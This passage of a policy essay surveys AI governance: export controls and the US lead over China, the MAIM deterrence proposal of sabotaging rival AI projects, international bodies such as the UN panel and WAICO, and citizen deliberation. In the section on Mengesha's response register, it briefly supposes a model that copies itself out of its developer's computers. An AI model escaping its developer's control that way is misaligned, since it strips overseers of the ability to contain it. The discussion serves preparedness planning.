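How much a slowdown shrinks the American lead depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following American models, as a made-up example shows. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and run at half speed for a year, so they make six months of progress at today's pace. If Chinese companies keep going at full speed, they make twelve months of progress and the lead shrinks to two months. If half of Chinese progress comes from following American models, and that half slows down equally, they make nine months of progress and the lead shrinks only to five months. Slowing down therefore shrinks the lead, but by less than it first appears to. Leavy (2026) takes a more pessimistic view in *Anthropic’s AI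 slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and he would be right if Chinese companies could do nearly everything themselves.

Export controls are meant to widen the lead. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, and the Netherlands keeps ASML from selling China the most advanced chip-making machines, so Chinese companies can neither buy enough top chips nor easily make their own. With less compute, they can run fewer large training runs, experiments and AI agents. As agents take over more research, a country with more chips in effect has more researchers.

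Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models and says democracies lead in it partly because of export controls. It concludes that America and its allies mostly need to avoid squandering their advantage. In his November essay, Amodei supports three bills to tighten the controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the bills as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

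Critics reply that the controls spur China to build substitutes. When Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's best chips, Huawei gains customers and Beijing has a strong reason to pay for Huawei's factories. This is partly true, but on Epoch AI's figures Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. For the few years that matter most to Amodei, the controls probably slow China more than the substitutes help it, though that could easily change over 20 years.

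The controls may do more harm to diplomacy. Amodei had already argued for stronger policy in a June essay, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. The Decoder criticised that essay as Cold War logic, in which like-minded democracies use supply chains and export controls to separate themselves from autocracies. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A government that expects to fall permanently behind has little reason to cooperate and some reason to take drastic action.

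Bauschard also asks what a "lead" means. A country can have the best model for six months and still be behind in manufacturing, energy or the number of engineers, and it is unclear how that lead would turn into military dominance. If AI became powerful enough to make those other strengths irrelevant, the United States might not be able to control it either.

Supporters of the controls can answer that they give Washington something to trade, but that is true only if Washington is willing to relax them. China might accept inspections, for example, in return for chips that inspectors could track. Amodei, however, wants to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay whatever China does, China would have to join because it feared the technology itself or wanted something else. At their September summit, the two governments set up a hotline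 for reporting AI incidents with the controls still in place, so modest cooperation is possible without lifting them.

### Deterrence without an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies less on cooperation. In it, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states can restrain one another through threats. A state that believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, or lose control of it, could disable the rival's project. If every leading state knows this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

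A state would begin by spying on the rival's project. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for example by having hackers or insiders spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons, and finally bomb them. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that data centres are so vulnerable that MAIM already describes the world. It opposes a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, which China would probably notice and might attack. It supports keeping the United States competitive, making more chips there and keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

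Critics doubt that rivals would know where the red line is, because AI improves a little at a time, while a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Proponents answer that states should explain in advance what they will not tolerate, particularly an attempt to have AI do AI research by itself in a fast, self-improving loop. This line looked clearer in 2025 than it does now, when AI agents already do part of the research and METR and Anthropic disagree over whether Anthropic's models have reached its early warning threshold. If an assessor with inside access cannot settle the matter with the company, a foreign intelligence service could easily get it wrong.

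Escalation is an even greater danger, because a government whose data centre has just been blown up may not accept that its rival meant only to delay a training run. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that both sides discuss the escalation ladder beforehand, so that each recognises a limited attack as limited, and that they build data centres far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people. These are sensible precautions, but they work better for bombs than for covert sabotage, because a state that denies having spoiled a training run cannot easily reassure the victim that it will stop there.

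A state might also hide its project. To counter this, the paper relies on spies, weak security at AI companies and the size of frontier data centres, which take a long time to build and could be attacked before they are finished. Epoch AI's satellite study of Huawei's Horinger site supports the point about size, but such estimates are rough, and satellite images can't show improvements in algorithms. The approach also conflicts with Amodei's plan. Companies need strong security to prevent theft and contain dangerous models, but better security makes it harder for a rival to see what they are doing or to stop them.

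Deterrence is more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do without an agreement than as a plan, because a single misjudgement could start a war. It could help bring about something better, since a state that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors confirm that it is not seeking dominance. The proposal also supports more transparency between rivals.

### Is a lead held by democracies democratic?

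In the September version of Amodei's plan, "democratic coordination" meant coordination among companies that happen to be in democracies, with unelected executives setting the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself, particularly on the advice of a man whose company is winning the race. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Even a sincere executive can find it hard to choose a limit that costs shareholders a great deal.

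The White House Accord does little to change who decides. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the board answers to shareholders. The president who signed the accord was elected, which gives it some public authority, but the public has no say in setting the standards and no way to enforce them.

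Government control could also be undemocratic if one office holds all of it. In June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. So a democracy can act on AI within days when its executive wants to. But by the end of September the same administration was telling companies to regulate themselves. Power that one administration can use and drop so quickly gives the public little protection, and a president could use it to punish a company for its politics as easily as to prevent a disaster. Deterrence would concentrate power further, because a few officials acting in secret would decide whether to sabotage a foreign data centre.

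A law passed by Congress would be a clear improvement. Representatives would have to vote on it in public, courts could review how officials applied it, and voters could punish those who got it wrong. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving the states free to go further in most areas, and that a company's compliance should not protect it from liability for harm. Under these conditions, state legislatures and juries could still act if the federal rule were weak.

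Even a good American law would be written by lawmakers accountable only to Americans. Nearly all the frontier companies in the democratic world are in the United States, so a Dutch voter can influence what ASML sells but not what Anthropic trains. People outside the coalition would have still less influence. The Toda Peace Institute argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, governance cannot be limited to a group of democracies. It wants a UN General Assembly process on verification, and it wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in setting standards. It would also give a body with wider legitimacy the power to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. The United States and China would both have to consent to that, and the democracies hoped to avoid having to start with such an agreement.

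It is also unclear whether American voters would put staying ahead in AI first. In the AP-NORC poll, far more adults attached great importance to keeping AI under human control than to competing with China. Leaders who refuse to slow down for fear of losing the lead may be right that losing it would be dangerous, but they cannot assume that the public shares their priorities.

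## The case for overlapping international bodies

Governments can cooperate on AI before the United States and China sign a treaty, and without limiting cooperation to democracies. They have already set up several international bodies, each with its own members and a limited job. A state that would never admit foreign inspectors to its data centres may still send a delegation to a meeting. Supporters of a regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies like these, think the bodies can together achieve much of what no government would accept in a single treaty.

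### Many centres instead of one

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave the best-known defence of this approach, called polycentric governance, in which many independent centres of decision adjust to one another. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that shared fisheries or irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. They made their own rules, watched one another and punished cheats, mildly at first. Many economists had thought that such resources would be ruined unless a government took charge or somebody owned them. Ostrom later argued that cities and countries could cut emissions without waiting for a global treaty, learn from one another's attempts and come to trust partners who kept their word.

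Ostrom's cases fit AI only partly. Farmers who share a canal can see when a neighbour takes too much water, but an official in Beijing cannot see what a company in San Francisco is training. The farmers also deal with each other for decades, while an AI race might be over in a few years.

*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), by Kal Raustiala and David Victor, introduced the idea of a regime complex. It examined who controls the genetic material in crops and wild species, and found no single set of rules. Countries with many wild plants used an environmental treaty to claim sovereignty over them, while countries with seed and drug companies used trade law to strengthen patents. Neither agreement overruled the other. States took each issue to the forum that suited them and often left officials to sort out the contradictions later. The study explains how overlapping bodies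 behave, but does not show that they work well.

AI governance is already spread across overlapping bodies. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites an inventory of more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI, which are concentrated in Europe and only weakly specialised.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020) whether one central body would do better than several separate ones. It would carry more political weight, avoid duplicated work and be cheaper for poor countries to attend. But states would need years to create it, and they would have to choose between strict rules that few would accept and weak rules that everyone would. They might also get stuck with a bad design. The paper concluded that a central body could be better or worse than fragmentation, depending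 on how well it was designed. Guey and colleagues summarise its argument as being that fragmentation has real drawbacks, but competing forums can experiment and adapt.

The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026) recommends practical cooperation in particular domains before any comprehensive agreement on principles. It is based on 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO.

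### Five bodies and their powers

None of the five bodies below can order a company to stop training a model.

| Body | Who belongs | What it can compel | What it has produced | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all UN regions | Nothing | Preliminary report, July 2026; first thematic briefs | Voted against appointing its members | Backs the UN as the main venue |
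| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states; companies, researchers and civil society also attend | Nothing | Geneva meeting, July 2026; co-chairs' summary, September | Joined the consensus that created it, but rejects central control of AI | Backs the UN as the main venue |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Open to European states, the EU and other states that helped negotiate it | Binds states that ratify it, once in force | A treaty, open for signature since September 2024 | Signed in 2024 | Took no part |
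| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Nothing | Joint tests of AI models | Convened it in 2024 | Outside |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding states | Has no stated role in policing developers | Founding agreement, July 2026 | Outside | Founder, host and first to ratify |

### Evidence and discussion at the United Nations

The UN panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reviews existing research and reports every year. It resembles the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, but works much faster. A full IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, and governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries. The AI panel has no such layer of government approval, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote the piece, represented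 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Those countries wanted governments to have some administrative role and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

The richer countries largely prevailed, which made the panel quicker and more independent but gave governments less reason to feel bound by its findings. The panel's independence from industry is less secure, because four of its 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies.

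The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It adds that policymakers need evidence, but may lose their chance to act if they wait until it is conclusive. The panel can give every government the same findings at the same time, which makes it harder for any of them to plead ignorance, but it can't make them act on those findings.

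Five days later the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. The General Assembly had created it by consensus in 2025, and more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). In their speeches, the governments agreed on little. Statements by the EU, Australia and Uruguay tied AI to international human rights law, while those by Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The most promising common theme was access to AI technology. Most countries lack it, and they could make specific commitments about it.

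The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. The panel will publish another report before then and must present it at the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs have to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities in time for a UN review in September 2027. The previous co-chairs reported that governments still differed on the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance, so any text they all accept may well be vague. It would also arrive about two years after the General Assembly created the Dialogue, whereas OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks in seven months.

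The Trump administration opposes a larger UN role. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members, while 117 countries voted in favour. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue controls anything, so Washington seems to be objecting to what they might become. Chinese statements, by contrast, present the UN as the main place to make global rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a 2025 report by a committee of the China-based World Internet Conference, also calls for a UN-centred system. Its contributors, led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) from Beijing and Cambridge, include experts from Alibaba, Tencent and several Western universities.

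### A rights treaty and a testing network

Only one of the five bodies, the Council of Europe, can impose detailed legal duties on states about how they govern AI. It is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* opened for signature in September 2024. States that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess risks and give people a way to complain. These duties apply directly to public authorities. For private companies, each state can choose to apply the treaty's terms or address the risks in some other way.

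Signing the treaty does not bind a state to any of this. The treaty comes into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all signed on the first day. In June 2025, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accompanied a proposal that the EU take the further step of concluding the treaty.

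The exemptions matter more than the number of parties. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exemption may be sensible for a university laboratory, but it might mean the treaty barely applies when AI companies use agents internally to build those agents' successors.

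The network of AI safety institutes deals more directly with frontier models. The Biden administration convened it in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The institutes are government offices that test models and develop ways to measure their capabilities. In joint exercises, several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results, which shows where a score depends on the tester or the language. One exercise in 2025 examined AI agents. The work is slow and technical, but a rule about a dangerous capability can't work across countries that measure that capability differently.

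The network survived the change of administration in Washington, though its members have since dropped "safety" from its name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no authority over companies, so an institute that wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's consent or a national law. China, the only country whose frontier developers are comparable in importance to those of the United States, is not a member.

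### China's new organisation

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the Global South, and UN secretary-general António Guterres called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, 2026, *Roundup*). Three days later, the foreign ministry said WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

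WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's priorities as training people and sharing technology, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. None of these involves limiting what frontier developers build. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, also cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members have nearly half the world's population. National population figures suggest about 40%, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

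To see how WAICO differs from its rivals, Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored 15 AI governance bodies and documents. They gave each 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several themes, then calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

On a scale where higher scores mean a text is closer to China's position, WAICO scored +2, the UN panel and Dialogue together 0, the safety-institute network −1 and the Council of Europe's convention −1.5. The formula has three themes on China's side and two on the other, so a document that stressed all five equally would score +1 and appear to lean towards China. The scores also depend on how the researchers read each text, and the researchers did not test whether other readers would agree. Still, the large gap between WAICO and the convention is believable. Guey and colleagues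 found that no existing organisation combined membership open to any state, no test of political values and a focus on development.

They finished their paper in June, before the signing, and predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, which was founded mostly by advanced economies. SESEC's membership list matches both predictions. Of the 37 states listed, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had also belonged to the Global Partnership.

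WAICO offers these countries help in getting computers and AI engineers, which Western-led bodies have mostly neglected. A government with few of either may care more about getting them than about the risks of superintelligence. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether WAICO's members will end up adopting Chinese standards. They could easily do so without being forced, because engineers trained on Chinese systems, in a country that runs Chinese models, will tend to find Chinese standards convenient.

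### Starting without a global agreement

Supporters need some reason to think such limited bodies can grow, and *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) offers one. It agrees that strategic mistrust makes binding global coordination unrealistic for now, and recommends starting within one country, between two friendly governments or in a single industry.

Mengesha is concerned with what happens after something goes wrong. AI companies' safety policies specify when a company will add safeguards or withhold a model, but they include little about how companies, cloud providers, hospitals and governments would act together if prevention failed. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's computers but then fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it was. The people in charge might then be learning one another's plans for the first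 time.

His remedy is a public register of responses, which would work roughly as follows:

1. An independent panel writes a set of scenarios, such as the escaped model.
2. Each company, infrastructure operator and government agency files a plan that states what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it has set aside.
3. Officials compare the plans. They might discover that a developer expects its cloud provider to shut down the servers, while the cloud provider intends to wait for a government order.
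4. Everyone practises in regular drills, and the panel revises the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

Countries could keep the most sensitive plans confidential. Two national registers would need only procedures compatible enough to connect later, which are much easier to agree on than identical rules.

Mengesha uses laboratory games about climate change to explain why knowing other people's plans matters. Players in these games can avert a shared catastrophe if they contribute enough money between them. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it to succeed, because each expects the others to contribute too little. AI poses a similar problem, since nobody knows where the point of no return lies. A register can't locate that point, but it could reduce each participant's doubt about what the others will do.

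Mengesha answers critics who call a partial arrangement irrelevant by arguing that lasting international regimes often begin locally and expand as trust builds. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer partly supports this. Only 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed it in 1987, and every UN member eventually joined. But the Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and companies developed substitutes for the chemicals it banned. Cooperation on climate change also grew through many overlapping bodies, but global emissions kept rising for decades. Small agreements seem to grow when countries gain something by joining or lose something by staying out. WAICO can offer training and technology, but neither the UN panel nor the testing network has much to offer a government that distrusts it.

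Mengesha also argues that an imperfect mechanism now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions learn by operating. This is convincing for drills and incident reports, which cost little. It would be less convincing if governments pointed to a register as proof that they had dealt with the danger. He acknowledges a similar problem, warning that organisations may file plans they have no intention or ability to carry out.

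### Choosing the easiest forum

When several bodies cover the same subject, a state can choose to work through the one that demands least of it. China can promote development through WAICO, where nobody will press it about surveillance, while the United States can work through a testing network that imposes no rules on American companies. Companies can do something similar. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, warn of "venue shopping", in which firms that operate across borders exploit differences between rules. They also note that honest firms struggle to tell which of the many standards apply to them.

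Supporters answer that a single body would not remove the incentive to avoid obligations. A powerful state that disliked the body's rules could stay out or weaken them from within. Several forums also help weaker states, which can take a proposal elsewhere when a great power blocks it. Faveri and colleagues suggest reducing the harm through interoperability, in which rule-makers deliberately make their rules overlap and fit together, for instance by writing the same technical standard into different national laws. This works well for product testing but badly where governments disagree about the purpose of a rule, as they do about human rights.

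### Rivalry between the bodies

Overlapping bodies can also waste effort by competing for members, money and influence. Oweke says UN agencies already do this, fighting over mandates and lobbying governments as donations shrink. Guey and colleagues think WAICO could become a competitor to Western-led groups, a complement to the UN or a caucus in which developing countries prepare a common position. They find that the caucus role fits its design best.

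Overlapping memberships give some grounds for hope. Kenya helped found both the testing network and WAICO, and Georgia has signed the European treaty and joined WAICO. A country in both camps could bring a testing method from one to the other without direct negotiations between the United States and China. But Kenya has no frontier developer, and officials in the network would hardly let it pass on sensitive results. Countries in this position can probably spread common methods and vocabulary but are unlikely to broker limits on frontier AI.

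### The developer that declines

A company can ignore every one of these bodies. If an American developer refuses to show an unreleased model to the testing network, the network cannot force it to. The UN panel can only report the refusal, and the United States is not a member of WAICO. The European treaty works through national governments, so it depends on the US government, which has declined to act.

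The usual reply is that international bodies rarely command companies directly and that national governments enforce the rules through their own laws. A panel's finding can persuade a legislature, and governments can make passing a shared test a condition for selling a product, as the EU can under its AI Act. Mengesha proposes that governments reward good response plans with public contracts or access to public computing power, and require companies to post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. These are practical ways to influence a reluctant developer if a government with power over it wants to use them.

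For frontier AI, that usually means the United States or China. Customers elsewhere have some influence, particularly in large markets, but they can more easily restrict what a company sells than what it trains for its own use. The bodies could make a later agreement between the two powers easier by giving them common measurements, a record of incidents and officials who know each other. The bodies cannot currently do the central job of the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, because none tracks chips, inspects data centres or limits training.

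### Equal states and unequal people

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes differences in how these bodies count votes, how large a majority they need and whether their decisions are binding. In the UN General Assembly every state has one vote, so Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 people, has as many votes as India, with over 1.4 billion. That gives Saint Kitts and Nevis about 30,000 times India's voting power per person. Weighting votes by population would correct this but would give the Chinese government one of the two largest shares, even though Chinese citizens cannot vote it out.

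The General Assembly also treats elected and unelected governments alike. If authorisation has to come from voters, many of its members lack it. But excluding them would leave their citizens with no voice on a technology that affects them, and China would not take part. Including every government is probably the better choice for a forum that only gathers evidence and compares views. It would be harder to defend if the forum could make binding rules, because unelected governments could then outvote elected ones.

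The Council of Europe has the strongest claim to democratic authorisation. Most of its members have elected governments, it expelled Russia in 2022, and in many countries parliament must approve a treaty before the state can ratify it. Its weakness is participation, because civil society groups could observe the negotiations on its AI treaty but were excluded from the smaller group in which states drafted the text.

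The United Nations organisers of the Global Dialogue invited civil society, academics and companies to submit proposals and attend alongside governments. But only governments will negotiate the "common understandings", and advocates of a citizens' track at the UN want the public to take part more regularly. The scientific panel's members are not accountable to voters, which is reasonable as long as they assess evidence and leave the decisions to others. Elected governments can mostly instruct or dismiss the officials in the testing network, but its work is so technical that few legislators follow it.

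WAICO has the weakest democratic credentials of the five. Its members include Brazil, South Africa and other countries with competitive elections, but also Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Myanmar. Its Council can admit outside states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, but this provision does not cover civil society groups. However, WAICO gives poorer countries a place in an organisation devoted to a problem they care about, which the Western-led bodies seldom do.

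The translator in Lima would gain a little from this arrangement. Peru has a vote in the General Assembly and helped negotiate the European treaty, but was not a founder of either the testing network or WAICO. Its elected government could ratify the treaty and give her a way to complain if a Peruvian agency used AI to deny her a benefit. But the government could not use any of the five bodies to stop a California company from training a more dangerous model.

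## The case for letting citizens deliberate on AI

The translator in Lima can reach the UN's AI bodies only through Peru's government, which represents about 34 million people and has many other issues to pursue there. Advocates of citizen deliberation want people like her to take part directly, through mini-publics chosen by lot. Most want these to work alongside elections and treaties, not replace them.

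### Who should have a say

Advocates of citizen deliberation start from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a collective decision should have a say in it. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, traces it to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Someone with no say in a decision that shapes her life is subject to forces she cannot control.

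Democracies mostly follow a different rule and give the vote to citizens, nearly all of whom live in one territory. Goodin (2024), in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, explains why the two rules once covered similar groups of people. People who live near each other usually deal with each other more often, more deeply and on more subjects, so it made sense for them to decide things together. In a country cut off from the world, as Japan largely was before Commodore Perry arrived, the laws affected only the people who lived there. Goodin thinks distance was always a rough guide to who affects whom and has become a bad one.

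AI makes the mismatch worse. A company in San Francisco can release a model that someone in Lima is using within the hour. A translator there may lose commissions to it, and if it helps somebody make a dangerous virus, the virus will spread across borders. Elections are held within countries, and even there they are a blunt way to decide about AI. An American voter chooses between candidates who differ on dozens of subjects, and cannot use that vote to tell a company how its chatbot should answer a lonely teenager.

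Taken literally, the all-affected principle is absurd, because it would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that rejected suitors care a great deal about whom someone marries but have no right to help decide. Warren replies that an effect counts only if it bears on a person's ability to develop her capacities and govern her own life, and that larger effects give her a stronger claim to a say. That say can be a right to complain, an advocacy group or a seat in a deliberation, as well as a vote. On this reading, a translator who may lose her living has a stronger claim than a user who dislikes a chatbot's tone, and neither needs a vote in US congressional elections.

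Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that even a narrower version settles who should decide. A hiring decision affects the job candidates most, yet nobody thinks they should sit on the panel. She thinks the right people to decide depend on what the decision is for, and that affected interests more often bear on what those people should consider. This is a good objection to giving a citizens' group the final word merely because its members are affected. It is a much weaker objection to letting the group advise, since asking people is a sensible way to learn their interests.

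Releasing a model is less of an AI company's own business than hiring is, because a rejected candidate can apply elsewhere, while the translator cannot move to a world without the model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues that the moral case for sharing a decision is stronger when it imposes costs or benefits on outsiders, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the trouble of consulting them. The paper gives the safety threshold for releasing a more capable model as an example. Minor design choices, such as the colour of the app's icon, would meet none of these conditions.

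### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

AI companies often say they are democratising AI when they mean something quite different from sharing decisions. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separate four meanings:

- Democratising use means making AI easy and cheap for anyone to use. Microsoft once promised to take AI "from the ivory towers and make it accessible to all".
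- Democratising development means helping more people build AI. Over 1,000 volunteers, for example, spent a year creating BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.
- Democratising profits means spreading the money. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever reached a level such as 1% of the world's economic output.
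- Democratising governance means giving more people influence over how companies and governments handle the other three.

These aims can conflict. An AI tool for discovering drugs would directly help a fairly small number of pharmaceutical researchers, but other people could use it to design poisons. If a citizens' group recommended limiting it to licensed laboratories, that would make governance more democratic while making use less so. Seger and colleagues think governance should take priority, because wider access is good only if it suits the people it affects. They would call the other aims "broad accessibility".

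The distinction matters when a company gives its model away in the name of democracy. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended publishing the company's image generator by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". As Seger and colleagues note, he did not discuss who should make such a high-stakes decision. A small, unelected group had decided to let anyone use the model.

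### Why advocates choose people by lot

Nobody can hold a world election on AI, and several of the governments that would have to agree to one do not hold free elections at home. An open consultation is much easier to run, but respondents choose themselves, and lobbyists and enthusiasts have the most time to respond. Seger and colleagues think this self-selection leaves open consultations with only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy.

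A lottery needs no parties or campaigns, and organisers can hold one for a city, for a company's users or for the whole world. Seger and colleagues report that deliberation has gained some acceptance even under authoritarian governments, under the less threatening name of "deliberative governance". This makes deliberation unusually practical in a divided world, but it is also a reason to examine closely what those governments do with the results.

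Lotteries give each person an equal chance of having a say, which is less than the all-affected principle seems to require. In a world assembly of 100 people, with seats divided by national population, India and China would each have about 17 seats. Peru would average less than half a seat, and the translator's chance of being selected would be about one in 80 million. She would have to accept that people like her can represent her, as jurors represent the public.

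### A citizens' assembly

The best-known kind of mini-public is the citizens' assembly. Suppose a government wants to know whether an AI system may refuse a welfare claim without a person checking the decision. Practice varies, but the process would go roughly like this:

1. The government writes the question, called the remit, and says what it will do with the answer.
2. Organisers send invitations to 10,000 randomly chosen households, and 400 people volunteer.
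3. The organisers balance the group. Half of the volunteers have degrees, say, but only 30% of adults do. The organisers therefore reserve 30 of the 100 seats for graduates and 70 for everyone else, then draw lots within each group. They balance age, sex and region at the same time.
4. Members hear evidence from engineers, welfare officials and people whose claims a computer wrongly refused. They can question these witnesses and ask for others.
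5. Members deliberate in small groups. Facilitators stop the most talkative from taking over and mix the groups between sessions.
6. The assembly drafts recommendations, votes on them and publishes them with its reasons. The government then replies.

In this example, graduates who volunteer have a 15% chance of a seat and non-graduates who volunteer have a 35% chance. Organisers set unequal odds deliberately to make the assembly look more like the country. But they can only correct for traits they know about. The 400 volunteers may be more public-spirited than the people who threw the letter away, or more worried about AI, and quotas for age or education won't fix that. Paying members and covering childcare bring in some of the people who would otherwise refuse.

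The organisers also have a lot of power before anyone deliberates. If the remit is to decide how to make automated refusals fair, members may never get to ask whether the government should automate them. Advocates usually recommend that an advisory board whose members hold opposing views check the question and the list of witnesses, which helps if the government doesn't pick the board.

Organising citizen deliberation across borders also means arranging translation and travel, and settling who is supposed to listen to the results. Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five possible designs. Citizens could review AI summits and scientific reports, or meet in an independent global assembly. Organisers could also run separate dialogues around the world, gather views online, or add AI to deliberations on other subjects. Reviewing the UN scientific panel's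 annual report would be a natural place to begin, since the panel already has a timetable and governments must receive its findings. An independent assembly would be freer to choose its subject, but it might struggle to find anyone obliged to respond.

### A deliberative poll

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the late 1980s. It measures how people's opinions change when they have had a chance to learn and talk. Unlike members of an assembly, participants don't have to agree on a text.

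Pollsters first ask a random sample a set of questions. Participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small moderated groups and question a panel of experts who disagree. At the end, they privately answer the first set of questions again. Ideally, a control group answers both times without deliberating in between.

Suppose 40% of participants want to ban AI companions for children before the discussion, and 55% do afterwards. In the control group, support rises from 40% to 43%, perhaps because of something in the news that week. The deliberation then accounts for about 12 of the 15 points. An ordinary survey, such as the AP-NORC poll on the pace of AI, measures only what people think before deliberating.

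Because answers are private, participants have less reason to go along with the most outspoken person in their group. They also don't need to reach a compromise, so a group that stays divided still produces a useful result. But the pollsters write the questions, so if the best policy isn't on the questionnaire, participants may discuss it all weekend without it appearing in the results. Officials would still have to turn "55% support a ban" into a rule that defines "companion" and specifies who checks users' ages.

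### Voting on one another's statements

Online tools such as Polis let participants submit short statements, like "The AI should say when it is unsure", and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. Nobody can reply to a statement directly, which prevents most quarrels. The software then groups people who voted similarly.

To find statements that appeal to every group, Polis first calculates agreement within each one:

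agreement = (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies the results together to get the statement's score. Here is how that works with a group of 100 voters and a group of 50:

| | First group | Second group | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement one | 80 of 100 agree: 81/102 = 0.79 | 30 of 50 agree: 31/52 = 0.60 | 73% | 0.79 × 0.60 = 0.47 |
| Statement two | 95 of 100 agree: 96/102 = 0.94 | 5 of 50 agree: 6/52 = 0.12 | 67% | 0.94 × 0.12 = 0.11 |

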